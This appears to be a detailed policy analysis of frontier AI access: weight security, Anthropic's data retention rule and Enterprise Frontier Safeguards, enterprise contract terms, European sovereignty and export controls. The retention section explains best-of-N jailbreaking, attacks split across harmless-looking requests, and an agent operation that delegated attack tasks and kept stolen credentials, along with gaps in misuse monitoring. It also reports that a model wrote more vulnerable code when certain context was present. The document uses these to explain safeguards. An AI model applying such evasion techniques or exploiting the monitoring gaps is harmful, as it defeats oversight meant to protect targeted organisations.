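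A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. If a data centre limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to, say, 10 megabits a second, a remote thief needs more than nine days to copy the file, and the developer may notice in time. At a customer's site, an employee could carry out a one-terabyte drive in a pocket. Encryption would make the drive useless without the keys, and some newer chips keep the weights encrypted except during processing. But an attacker who has the whole machine can spend months trying to get around these protections.

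The developers' safety frameworks set different security targets. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework recommends about SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and SL3 or SL4 for those that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. Anthropic raised its security standard for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to stop criminals and other non-state groups, but not the most sophisticated state attackers. Its policy at the time also required it to document how it would protect a model in another company's environment. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires its strongest protections for models at the Critical level, such as Astra, even during development.

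These frameworks don't forbid installations on customers' premises, but they make the developer responsible for showing that each site is secure enough. One inspection of a large cloud can cover thousands of customers, while a bank that runs the model on its own premises would need a separate one. The developer might earn too little from that sale to justify the work or the risk.

The exceptions are mostly sites with unusually strong security, or cases where the developer supplies the equipment. Los Alamos, which runs OpenAI's o3 on a classified supercomputer, already protects nuclear secrets. Google installs Gemini on disconnected hardware that it supplies, so it can control how the machine stores and decrypts the weights. Having no outside connection makes remote attacks much harder, but it also means Google can't watch for misuse or quickly fix a jailbreak, and the customer has to wait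 for someone to bring in updates.

Google can make this offer more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic because it already sells the cloud software and hardware as well as the model. Anthropic does not appear to offer Fable for installation on ordinary customers' premises. A company that insists on keeping everything in its own building can use Gemini, an open-weight model, or a closed model from a smaller developer such as Mistral or Cohere, both of which install models on customers' own machines.

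## What terms can enterprise buyers win?

Enterprise buyers got Anthropic to redesign a safety measure, its 30-day retention rule for Fable. Companies' prompts may contain source code, patient records or the details of a merger, and many regulated companies would not use the model under the rule. Twelve weeks after introducing the rule in June 2026, Anthropic offered to let customers store the retained copy themselves. This was a partial win, because many had wanted no copy at all.

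### Why Anthropic wanted a copy

Before June, many business customers had zero data retention, meaning Anthropic did not store their prompts or answers. On June 9, Anthropic ended that option on every platform for its Covered Models, its label for models with extra rules on data retention and access. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models, versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos. Older Claude models kept their existing terms.

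Anthropic's reason was that some misuse is visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. If each has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who tries 500 has about a 92% chance of at least one success. A filter that checks each prompt separately and keeps no record can't show that someone has made 500 attempts.

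Other attacks use requests that each look harmless alone. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in a separate conversation, asks which security tools can detect remote access. A thief using an employee's stolen access key may also look like an ordinary user until someone compares the requests with the employee's usual ones. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

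These examples make a good case for keeping some data for some time, but they don't show that 30 days is the right period. A patient attacker could spread the work over two months. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that Anthropic has not argued that 30 days is right.

### Why banks, hospitals and European firms objected

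The change was greatest for customers of Amazon Bedrock, which had not shared prompts with the developer of any earlier model. To use Fable 5 at launch, customers had to agree to share their data with Anthropic, and AWS warned them that the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, Bedrock had passed many companies' legal and security reviews because of the old guarantee.

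A company that accepted the new terms therefore had to repeat part of those reviews. Anthropic became a "sub-processor", an extra company handling the customer's data, so the customer might have to amend contracts, update its records and notify its own clients. Security teams had no advance notice, and the data-sharing setting went live at the same minute as the model. AWS's web console had no control for the setting, so administrators had to use the programming interface. InfoQ also found that changes to the setting were logged separately from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a company's existing alarms might have missed an employee switching it on.

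The data retention rule was a particular problem for hospitals. One Reddit user, whose company handled health data under a privacy agreement with AWS, asked whether Anthropic would sign one too. A German user called the rule "a deal breaker". Chris Farris, a security researcher at Securosis, worried that US authorities could demand the retained data from Anthropic under the CLOUD Act, which covers data that American companies hold abroad. But AWS is also American, so its European customers already faced some of this risk. Retention increased it mainly by creating records that would not otherwise have existed.

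Some organisations objected for reasons other than regulation. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs an AI benchmark, declined to test Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed the foundation's private questions, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

Anthropic and the cloud platforms later dropped the part of the arrangement that caused most of the problems on Bedrock, so retained data now stays with AWS for Bedrock customers and with Google for customers on Google's platform.

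### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On September 1 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which moves the stored data to the customer. It works roughly as follows.

1. The customer's prompts and the model's answers go into storage in the customer's own cloud account.
2. The customer can encrypt them with its own keys, decide who has access and log every use.
3. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or someone using stolen credentials.
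4. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create an alert called a Safety Case. It contains no prompts or answers, and the customer's security staff can retrieve it and investigate.

When a customer uses Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud platform runs the monitoring and the data stays in its environment. According to Pogorelec, staff at Anthropic and the cloud platforms can't review the conversations.

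More than 100 customers helped shape the design, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. They included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, worked out who should hold the data and the keys and when a person might look at a conversation. Wells Fargo's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, said the result "gives us exactly what we asked for". Anthropic chose these customers and published their praise, so that praise is poor evidence of what the wider market wanted, but it does show that the banks' requests influenced the design.

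Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on November 23 that Anthropic's business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. This option is in public beta for direct sales and on AWS and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. In the meantime, Anthropic has let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications.

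### What Anthropic kept

Anthropic gave up custody of the data but kept the monitoring and, under its August plan, the 30-day period. Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, argued that moving a mandatory copy is different from abolishing it. Anthropic describes EFS as offering the privacy of zero data retention, which is fair for a customer worried mainly about Anthropic's employees but less accurate for one worried about hackers or lawsuits. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, and OpenAI said that customers with zero retention were unaffected because it had never stored their data. A customer using EFS, by contrast, has a record that a court might order it to produce.

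The monitoring software also has to read the conversations, wherever they are. Customers who hold their own encryption keys must let the software decrypt the data, so they still have to trust it and whoever runs it.

Anthropic's usage policy and real-time safety classifiers still apply to all traffic. Anthropic can change or withdraw the interim zero-retention offer, including in response to misuse. A bank that builds an important tool during the interim period therefore needs to be ready to adopt EFS or go back to an older model.

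EFS may also catch less than the June rule did. Anthropic originally wanted to compare activity across accounts, but attacks spread over several companies are probably harder to connect if each customer's data stays in its own storage. Alerting the customer also doesn't help if the customer is the attacker, which may be why Anthropic checks organisations' eligibility before giving them access.

### What OpenAI offered

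OpenAI announced its rival plan on August 19, while Anthropic's 30-day rule was still in force. OpenAI would keep offering zero data retention for frontier models and add Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests without showing the content to OpenAI's staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* says early testers reportedly included Microsoft and Databricks, and cites the Wall Street Journal's view that OpenAI was bidding for Anthropic's unhappy customers.

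| | Anthropic's June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | With Anthropic at first; on Bedrock and Google Cloud, now with the platform | Customer's cloud account | Storage the customer controls |
| Who can read them | Automated systems; approved reviewers in limited cases | Automated systems and the customer | Automated systems and the customer |
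| Who learns of a problem | The provider that reviews the data | Customer | Customer; OpenAI sees only its type and severity |

The two companies' offers are now much closer than they looked in August. OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days by default, and customers need its approval for zero retention. It can also make a model ineligible for zero retention for specific customers if it tells them in writing beforehand. In some of these cases it stores the data encrypted and normally excludes human review. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may store flagged content and have people read it. A buyer who chose OpenAI to avoid retention should check what happens if OpenAI uses these exceptions.

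The customers' influence on Anthropic is hard to separate from OpenAI's. Bloomberg reported Anthropic's planned change the day after OpenAI's announcement, which suggests that competition mattered. But the banks had spent months on the design by September 1, so OpenAI's offer can hardly have prompted the work. The offer probably made delay riskier for Anthropic, because customers who had been choosing between Fable 5 and an older Claude model could now take their most sensitive work to a competitor. Anthropic had acknowledged this danger in its August risk report, writing that the rule would be riskier for its business "if competitors do not follow".

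### Rules that a bank or hospital can't waive

Regulated companies can credibly threaten to walk away because they keep their legal duties even when a supplier does the work. They pass these duties on to suppliers through their contracts.

In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. Their contracts with technology suppliers must specify where the supplier processes data, what level of service it promises and how either side can end the agreement. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also let the customer and its supervisor inspect the supplier, and the customer needs a plan for ending its use of the service. European supervisors can oversee the most important suppliers directly. Their first list, from November 2025, named AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft but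 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. A bank therefore has another reason to buy models through a cloud platform, since its supervisor already knows the supplier.

US bank supervisors rely more on guidance. In 2023 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies reminded banks that they remain responsible for work they outsource, and advised them to consider audit rights, subcontractors and termination when negotiating supplier contracts. The guidance isn't binding in itself, but bank examiners look at how banks manage their suppliers.

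US law requires a hospital to have a business associate agreement with any supplier that handles patient data on its behalf. The supplier needs a similar agreement with its own subcontractors. Sending prompts from AWS to Anthropic therefore raised a legal question even for hospitals that already had an agreement with AWS.

However, these laws generally don't require zero retention. OpenAI's health agreement allows customers to process patient data through eligible services even if OpenAI retains it. The GDPR lets a supplier store personal data under a suitable contract and for a proper purpose, so *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) is too broad in reporting that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR. The Next Web's description of retention as "awkward to sign off" is more accurate. Many companies could probably have used Fable 5 legally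 after enough paperwork, and they refused because of the effort involved as well as the law.

This gave Anthropic a reason to compromise with the whole sector at once. A discount might win over a single bank that finds the paperwork too expensive, but all large banks answer to similar supervisors and have made similar promises to clients, so Anthropic would have had to solve much the same problem for each of them. The banks also had a group through which they could agree on what to ask for, which ordinary software buyers seldom have.

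### Indemnity, retirement, audit and service levels

Large buyers negotiate several other terms, some of which developers now offer as standard.

Between September 2023 and January 2024, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all introduced copyright indemnities, which are promises to cover business customers' legal costs if someone sues them for infringement. These indemnities typically exclude customers who deliberately infringe copyright or switch off the safeguards. Cover for other losses is harder to negotiate, because standard contracts often cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. If a bank pays $2 million a year and a data breach costs it $50 million, the cap leaves the bank with most of the loss. A large customer may get a higher cap for breaches, but a small one will usually have to buy insurance.

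Notice matters because a company may spend months testing a tool on a model that the developer then withdraws. In 2025, Anthropic's published policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, while Amazon promised six months on Bedrock. A bank that needs four months to validate a replacement would be better off with Bedrock's terms. Customers may also have to plan for a service closing without a direct successor, as happened when OpenAI closed its video-generation service for developers on September 24, 2026.

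Audit rights are harder to get from a developer than from a cloud platform. Developers usually offer outside auditors' reports on their general security. These help a buyer judge how the developer protects data, but not how well its misuse monitoring works or what it does with the content. When DeepLearning.AI compared the two companies' plans in August, neither had published an independent audit of its monitoring design.

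In a service-level agreement, a supplier promises that a service will be available for a stated share of the time. At 99.9%, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and at 99.5%, for 3.6 hours. The usual remedy is a credit on the next bill, which may be tiny compared with the cost of stopped work. Contracts also commonly excuse a supplier that must obey a government order, so few customers would probably have received compensation for the June shutdown.

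Customers can also pay to choose where a model runs. OpenAI charges 10% extra to keep data in a chosen region when customers use eligible models released since March 5, 2026. Customers who choose a region outside the United States also need OpenAI's approval and a contract amendment. European buyers may therefore pay more to meet a requirement that few American buyers have.

### How easily do customers switch?

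The available surveys suggest that companies seldom replace a supplier but often add another. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical leaders in mid-2025 and found that only 11% had changed suppliers in the previous year. Two-thirds had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. In a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers by Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, 37% of companies used five or more models, up from 29% a year before.

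Yet market shares moved quickly. Menlo estimated at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models had fallen from 50% to 27% in two years, while Anthropic's had risen from 12% to 40%. This is most likely because spending was growing so fast that new projects mattered more than old ones. A customer can therefore more credibly threaten to send its next project elsewhere than to move everything it has already built. Changing the model in a simple chatbot may be easy, but a company that has tuned a chain of AI agents to one model has to retest each step. These surveys are at least a year old, and both come from investors with an interest in the results.

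In the June dispute, customers could refuse Fable 5 without switching developers. AWS confirmed that the retention terms of older Claude models had not changed, so a bank could stay on Opus 4.8 and accept weaker performance. The bank gave up little by doing this, and Anthropic lost less than it would have if the bank had left. That changed as competitors improved, because each month on an older model gave the bank another reason to test another developer's model.

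### What small buyers get

Small companies mostly get the standard terms. Anthropic offers EFS only to eligible customers, and its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* states that applying does not guarantee access. Ordinary zero-retention agreements also need Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers under those agreements.

A small company that qualifies for EFS may still find it hard to use because, as Help Net Security noted, the customer's security team now has to investigate the alerts. A 20-person medical practice probably has nobody to do this, whereas a bank already has staff who watch for suspicious activity day and night. Storage is cheap. If a company sends a million requests a day and each takes up 100 kilobytes with its answer, 30 days of data comes to about three terabytes, which would cost around $70 a month at Amazon's usual storage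 price. Reading, writing and moving the data costs extra.

The practice may get better terms by buying a product from a larger company that has negotiated its own. Anthropic lets certain products built on Claude extend zero retention to their eligible business customers. Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data, and Rogo, which sells AI tools to financial institutions, were among those that endorsed EFS. A small buyer can benefit from a larger company's bargaining power, but it has to accept the product that company sells and trust one more supplier.

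### Have customers ever changed a release?

The retention dispute changed the terms on which Anthropic sold Fable, but not its decision to sell Fable or to keep Mythos from the public. Business customers do not appear, in any public case, to have made a developer release a frontier model it had meant to withhold, or to have stopped a planned release. They have little reason to stop one, since they can decline to buy a model they dislike. They have more reason to press for access to a restricted model, but they would have to persuade the developer, and now often the government, that they can be trusted with it.

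Customers have reversed the withdrawal of a model, but only temporarily. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days because so many people complained. Most of the pressure came from individual subscribers rather than large companies. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests.

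## What can governments and buyers outside the United States do?

Foreign governments and companies could not stop the June 2026 shutdown, and they can't fully protect themselves against another. They can limit the damage, mainly by keeping an open-weight model ready as a replacement. They can also store sensitive data where the US government can't easily reach it. Some politicians also want Europe to train its own frontier models, which would cost far more.

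### What they lost in June

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it went offline for about 19 days, so few foreign customers can have depended on it yet. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. They did lose access, but most could probably have gone back to Claude Opus 4.8.

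The loss of Mythos 5 was more serious for the few foreign organisations that used it for cyber defence, because Commerce restored it to US organisations first. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait until September.

European politicians mostly worried that access could be restricted again. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. The European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called Europe a trusted partner. According to *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026), the Commission accepted that powerful models may need restrictions but argued that these should not discriminate against such partners. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset" by the restrictions.

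Their dependence goes well beyond one model. According to EU figures that Nolan cites, the EU relies on other countries for more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity.

### The talks at Évian

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from June 15 to 17, while both models were still offline. Diplomatic sources told Reuters that the leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that President Emmanuel Macron led the talks and that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI took part. Macron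 argued that allies needed these tools to defend critical infrastructure, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*.

The summit produced little on access. A joint statement asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026), Macron listed nine agreed statements, none about frontier models. He said the G7 would build a platform for democracies to agree on common standards, and that ministers would meet in September to finish the work.

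The follow-up has been slow. On September 22 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his counterparts about setting up an AI safety organisation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The G7's digital ministers met online on October 20. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that their chair's statement called for a common approach to sharing information about risks and incidents, and mentioned a new high-level group as one option. That account mentions no scheme for access. By the time of the meeting, Fable 5 had been back for more than three months, and the United States, which would have to agree to any scheme, had little reason to hurry.

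### Market access and public purchasing

A government can usually decide who may sell in its own market. The EU can already order a developer to withdraw a model, but that would make little sense as a response to losing access to one. It would also hurt the wrong party, because Anthropic wanted to keep its foreign customers and the Commerce Department stopped it. Control over market access is more useful for getting concessions from a developer than for changing a US government decision.

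To put pressure on Washington, Europe would have to withhold something the United States needs. The best candidate is probably chipmaking equipment, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But a ban would reduce the supply of chips for everyone, including Europe, and ASML needs American components that Washington could withhold in return, so the threat would be hard to believe in a dispute about one model.

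The Decoder found European experts divided between those who want massive joint investment in European AI and those who think Europe can't compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Contracts offer only limited protection. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud services in Europe. But Microsoft would probably still have to obey the order while the case went on.

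Governments have more freedom over what they buy themselves. The European Parliament replaced Google with Qwant, a French search engine, and Germany, France and the Netherlands have moved some public-sector systems off Microsoft. Purchases like these give European suppliers income and experience. Buying this way helps much less with frontier AI, where Europe has no equivalent product to buy.

According to Fried in *Who Governs the Machine?*, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, argues that choosing technology for political reasons can make armies less effective. Karp has an interest in this argument because his company sells American software to European governments, but a defence ministry that buys a weaker model to stay independent does give up some capability.

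### What a sovereign cloud can protect

The American cloud companies sell three main types of sovereign cloud, according to Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford study published in July:

- The American company owns and runs the cloud but adds controls, such as local processing and encryption keys that the customer holds.
- A local company runs the cloud with the American company's software. In France, S3NS does this with Google's software, and Bleu, a French joint venture, does it with Microsoft's.
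- The cloud has no connection to the American company's global network, and sometimes none to the internet. Its buyers are mostly in defence, national security and critical infrastructure.

AWS's European Sovereign Cloud falls between the first two types. It is separate from AWS's other clouds and only EU residents operate it, but AWS owns it through German subsidiaries.

Buyers want protection from US demands for their data and from US orders that cut off their service. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores the data. Investigators need a warrant or other legal process. The Act can also apply to a European provider with enough business in the United States. An export order stops a company from supplying a product or service, regardless of who can read the data.

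| Layer | What the buyer can arrange | Does the CLOUD Act still reach the data? | Could an export order still cause a cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | A data centre in Europe | Yes, if the provider is under US jurisdiction | Yes |
| Keys | Encryption keys that only the customer holds | The provider can hand over only unreadable data | Yes |
| Staff | Only EU residents have administrative access | Probably, if an American parent can instruct them | Yes, though local staff may keep existing systems running |
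| Ownership | A European company controls the operator | Usually not, unless the operator is itself under US jurisdiction | Yes, if the operator needs American technology |
| Software updates | The operator checks and installs them itself | Only if an update opens a way to the data | Yes, new updates could stop |
| The model | A copy of the weights on the customer's own machines | No, if no US-linked company holds the data | An installed copy keeps working, but new versions could stop |

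Buyers ask about location more than any other layer, but it protects them least. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement, though he said it had not happened. Encryption keys held by the customer protect stored files better. They help less with AI, because a model needs the unencrypted prompt to answer it. Some chips can keep data encrypted in memory during this step, but the customer then has to trust the chip's maker, which is usually American.

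European ownership offers the most protection against demands for data, but S3NS would still need Google's updates. If an export order stopped those updates, S3NS could probably keep its existing software running for a while, but it could no longer fix security flaws properly. US rules can also restrict what people abroad do with American technology they already have, so continuing to use the software might be legally risky.

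None of these arrangements would have kept Fable 5 available in June, because the order applied to the model and Anthropic switched it off. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, similarly concludes that hosting American services on French soil might help France in negotiations but would not prevent a cut-off. Only an installed copy would keep working, such as the Gemini models that Google supplies on disconnected hardware, though the customer might be stuck with that version.

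Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the American companies' sovereignty products often change the form of a country's dependence without removing it. They point out that Microsoft and AWS promise to fight orders to suspend European services, which implies that the companies could be subject to such orders. The study relies mainly on companies' public announcements, so it is better evidence of what the products are designed to do than of how they would perform if services were actually cut off. A supplier can also withdraw for business reasons. OpenAI shelved its Stargate data centre project in Britain without a government order.

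### The EU's proposed cloud law

The European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act on June 3, nine days before the shutdown. It aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and would create four levels of assurance for clouds that public bodies use. At most, the US CLOUD Act could stop US providers from meeting the stricter levels, although Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) claimed that it would legally prevent any US provider from meeting the proposal's standards. Nolan reports that about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong sovereignty requirement and the other 90% would be open to all suppliers.

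Some critics consider the proposal too weak. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who leads a campaign for European technology, called the wider package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) argues that the Act treats dependence as an information-security problem and will probably preserve the status quo. Critics from outside the EU consider the Act discriminatory, according to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

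The Act was still a proposal on November 18. A week earlier, members of the European Parliament had presented a report on it and said the law should give Europe more control over essential technologies, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text. Even a strict version would do little about a repeat of June unless the cloud providers it favoured also had a frontier model that Washington couldn't withdraw.

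### Building a model at home

France's Mistral is Europe's strongest developer, but its models trail the American ones. In June it was reportedly trying to raise $3.5 billion. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing alone in the third quarter of 2026. Mistral can make useful models without matching this spending by concentrating on smaller ones, but it would be very hard to stay at the frontier with so much less money.

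Other countries are also trying to build their own models. RUSI reports that BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and other companies plan what they call Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". South Korea has chosen five teams to build national models, and India has given a similar task to the company Sarvam. These models may serve local languages better than American ones do, which is a good reason to build them even if they remain weaker overall.

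Domestic AI developers still need chips, and most use Nvidia's. US export controls on those chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, has suggested that the EU pool computing capacity with countries such as Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore. Pooling would spread the cost, but most of the chips would still be American designs.

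### Open-weight models as a fallback

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are good enough to be a useful fallback. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. RUSI calls the evidence for such figures contested, and the gap depends on the task. *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, from the transatlantic think tank GMF, says that leading Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of each, so the comparison may now be too favourable to the Chinese models.

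Downloading the weights is usually free, but running them isn't. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in half a byte, takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the server costs about $210,000 a year. If it produces 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second around the clock, a million tokens cost about $3.30, but if it is busy only 10% of the time, they cost about $33. A bank with steady demand might save money by renting its own server. A small company would do better to buy access from a European host that shares its servers among many customers.

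Several governments restrict Chinese AI, especially DeepSeek. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 over data protection. Australia and Taiwan barred government use the next month, and the Czech Republic banned its products from public administration that July. The main worry is that DeepSeek's own service sends data to China. A copy of the model running on a local server does not have to, but a broadly worded ban may cover it anyway.

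Hosting a model locally also doesn't change how it was trained. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of ordinary tests, and in 27% when testers wrote in the prompt that the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet. A buyer who wants to avoid Chinese models can use open-weight models from Mistral, Nvidia or OpenAI, though these usually perform somewhat worse.

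Governments outside Europe are often less worried about relying on Chinese models. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to African and Latin American customers, according to RUSI. These buyers are replacing some of their dependence on the United States with dependence on China. A Chinese developer can't recall weights it has published, but it could keep its next model closed.

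### How the United States limits China's access

The quality of this fallback depends partly on how many chips Chinese developers can get. Since November 2023, companies have needed a US licence to export advanced AI chips to any firm whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the firm receives them elsewhere. Commerce confirmed this in guidance on May 31, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig. In January, it had revised its licensing policy for certain chips, with conditions. One condition is that exporters tell Commerce about any intended remote users in China or with Chinese parents, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

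Chinese developers could still rent chips abroad. A Malaysian company, for example, could buy Nvidia servers and sell time on them to a developer in Beijing that never received any hardware. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 addresses this by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

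The rule puts much of the work on hosts, which need to find out who ultimately owns their customers and how much computing each one uses. It may have a stronger legal basis than the Fable 5 order, because it regulates chips that somebody has to physically export. It could also weaken the alternatives available to buyers in other countries. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

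American developers also exclude Chinese customers by choice. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024, although Microsoft continued to sell OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese businesses through Azure at the time. Anthropic has a broader ban, and since September 2025 has refused to serve companies under Chinese control wherever they operate, including any that are more than 50% Chinese-owned.

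Under Anthropic's terms, a Singapore company that is 60% owned by a Chinese parent can't buy Claude, even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore. Buying through Bedrock wouldn't help, because the same terms apply there. The company could download Kimi, but if it needed a lot of computing power, its host might need a US licence to serve it. A company with a 30% Chinese shareholder could probably buy Claude, unless that shareholder controlled it in some other way.

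### Self-reliance or managed dependence?

The French AI and Digital Council makes a strong case for self-reliance. Washington has now shown that it will cut off allies, so Europe can't assume that it will have the best cybersecurity models when it needs them. The council wants European governments to reserve part of their public supercomputers for frontier research and to recruit foreign engineers from American developers while US restrictions make those jobs less attractive. It also warns that new data centres in France won't help much if American companies use most of their capacity.

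Others argue that full independence is unrealistic and that countries should manage their dependence instead. Meinhardt and colleagues recommend building domestic capacity where it is critical, using foreign technology where it is efficient, and adopting open models to keep more choices available. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, told Nolan that if Europe trails by only a few percentage points, closing the gap may not be worth the cost. She favours smaller, more efficient models and alliances with like-minded countries.

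Managed dependence, in which a company uses an American frontier model but keeps an open-weight one ready as a backup, seems better for an ordinary company than giving up the American model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm gains €10 million a year by using the American model instead of the open-weight one. A 19-day shutdown would cost it €6 million if work stopped, but only about €0.5 million if it could switch to the backup at once. If keeping the backup tested and ready costs €0.4 million a year, it is worthwhile when the yearly chance of such a shutdown is above about 7%. Giving up the American model altogether would cost the firm €10 million every year to avoid a €0.5 million loss in a year with a shutdown.

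Governments face a greater risk than a 19-day interruption, because a cut-off during a dispute with Washington might last as long as the dispute. The possibility could also weaken a government's position in trade or defence talks, even if nobody mentioned it. It therefore makes sense for a government to pay for models it can run itself in hospitals, power grids and the armed forces, even if they are somewhat worse.

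Cyber defence is the hardest case, because a somewhat worse model may miss the flaw that an attacker finds. Open-weight models seem to be furthest behind in this area, and Europe has nothing comparable to Mythos. For now, a European agency that wants such a model has to get it from an American company, probably with the US government's approval.

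## Should the power to block or restrict models be reassigned?

The US government's power to decide who may use a model like Mythos rests on an export-control law that Congress wrote for other purposes and a review framework that the White House keeps private. Congress or a state could instead pass a law that gives the power to a regulator or requires cloud platforms to control access. Governments could also intervene less and rely on contracts, insurance and liability.

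### Three bills in Congress

The main argument for a statutory regulator is that neither developers nor a few officials should decide on their own when a model is too dangerous to sell. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Representative Sara Jacobs, quotes her saying "no industry gets to police itself". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) argued that Congress had already made this mistake with social media. A statute could also help developers, because they would know in advance what would get a model blocked.

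*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
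| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the developer |
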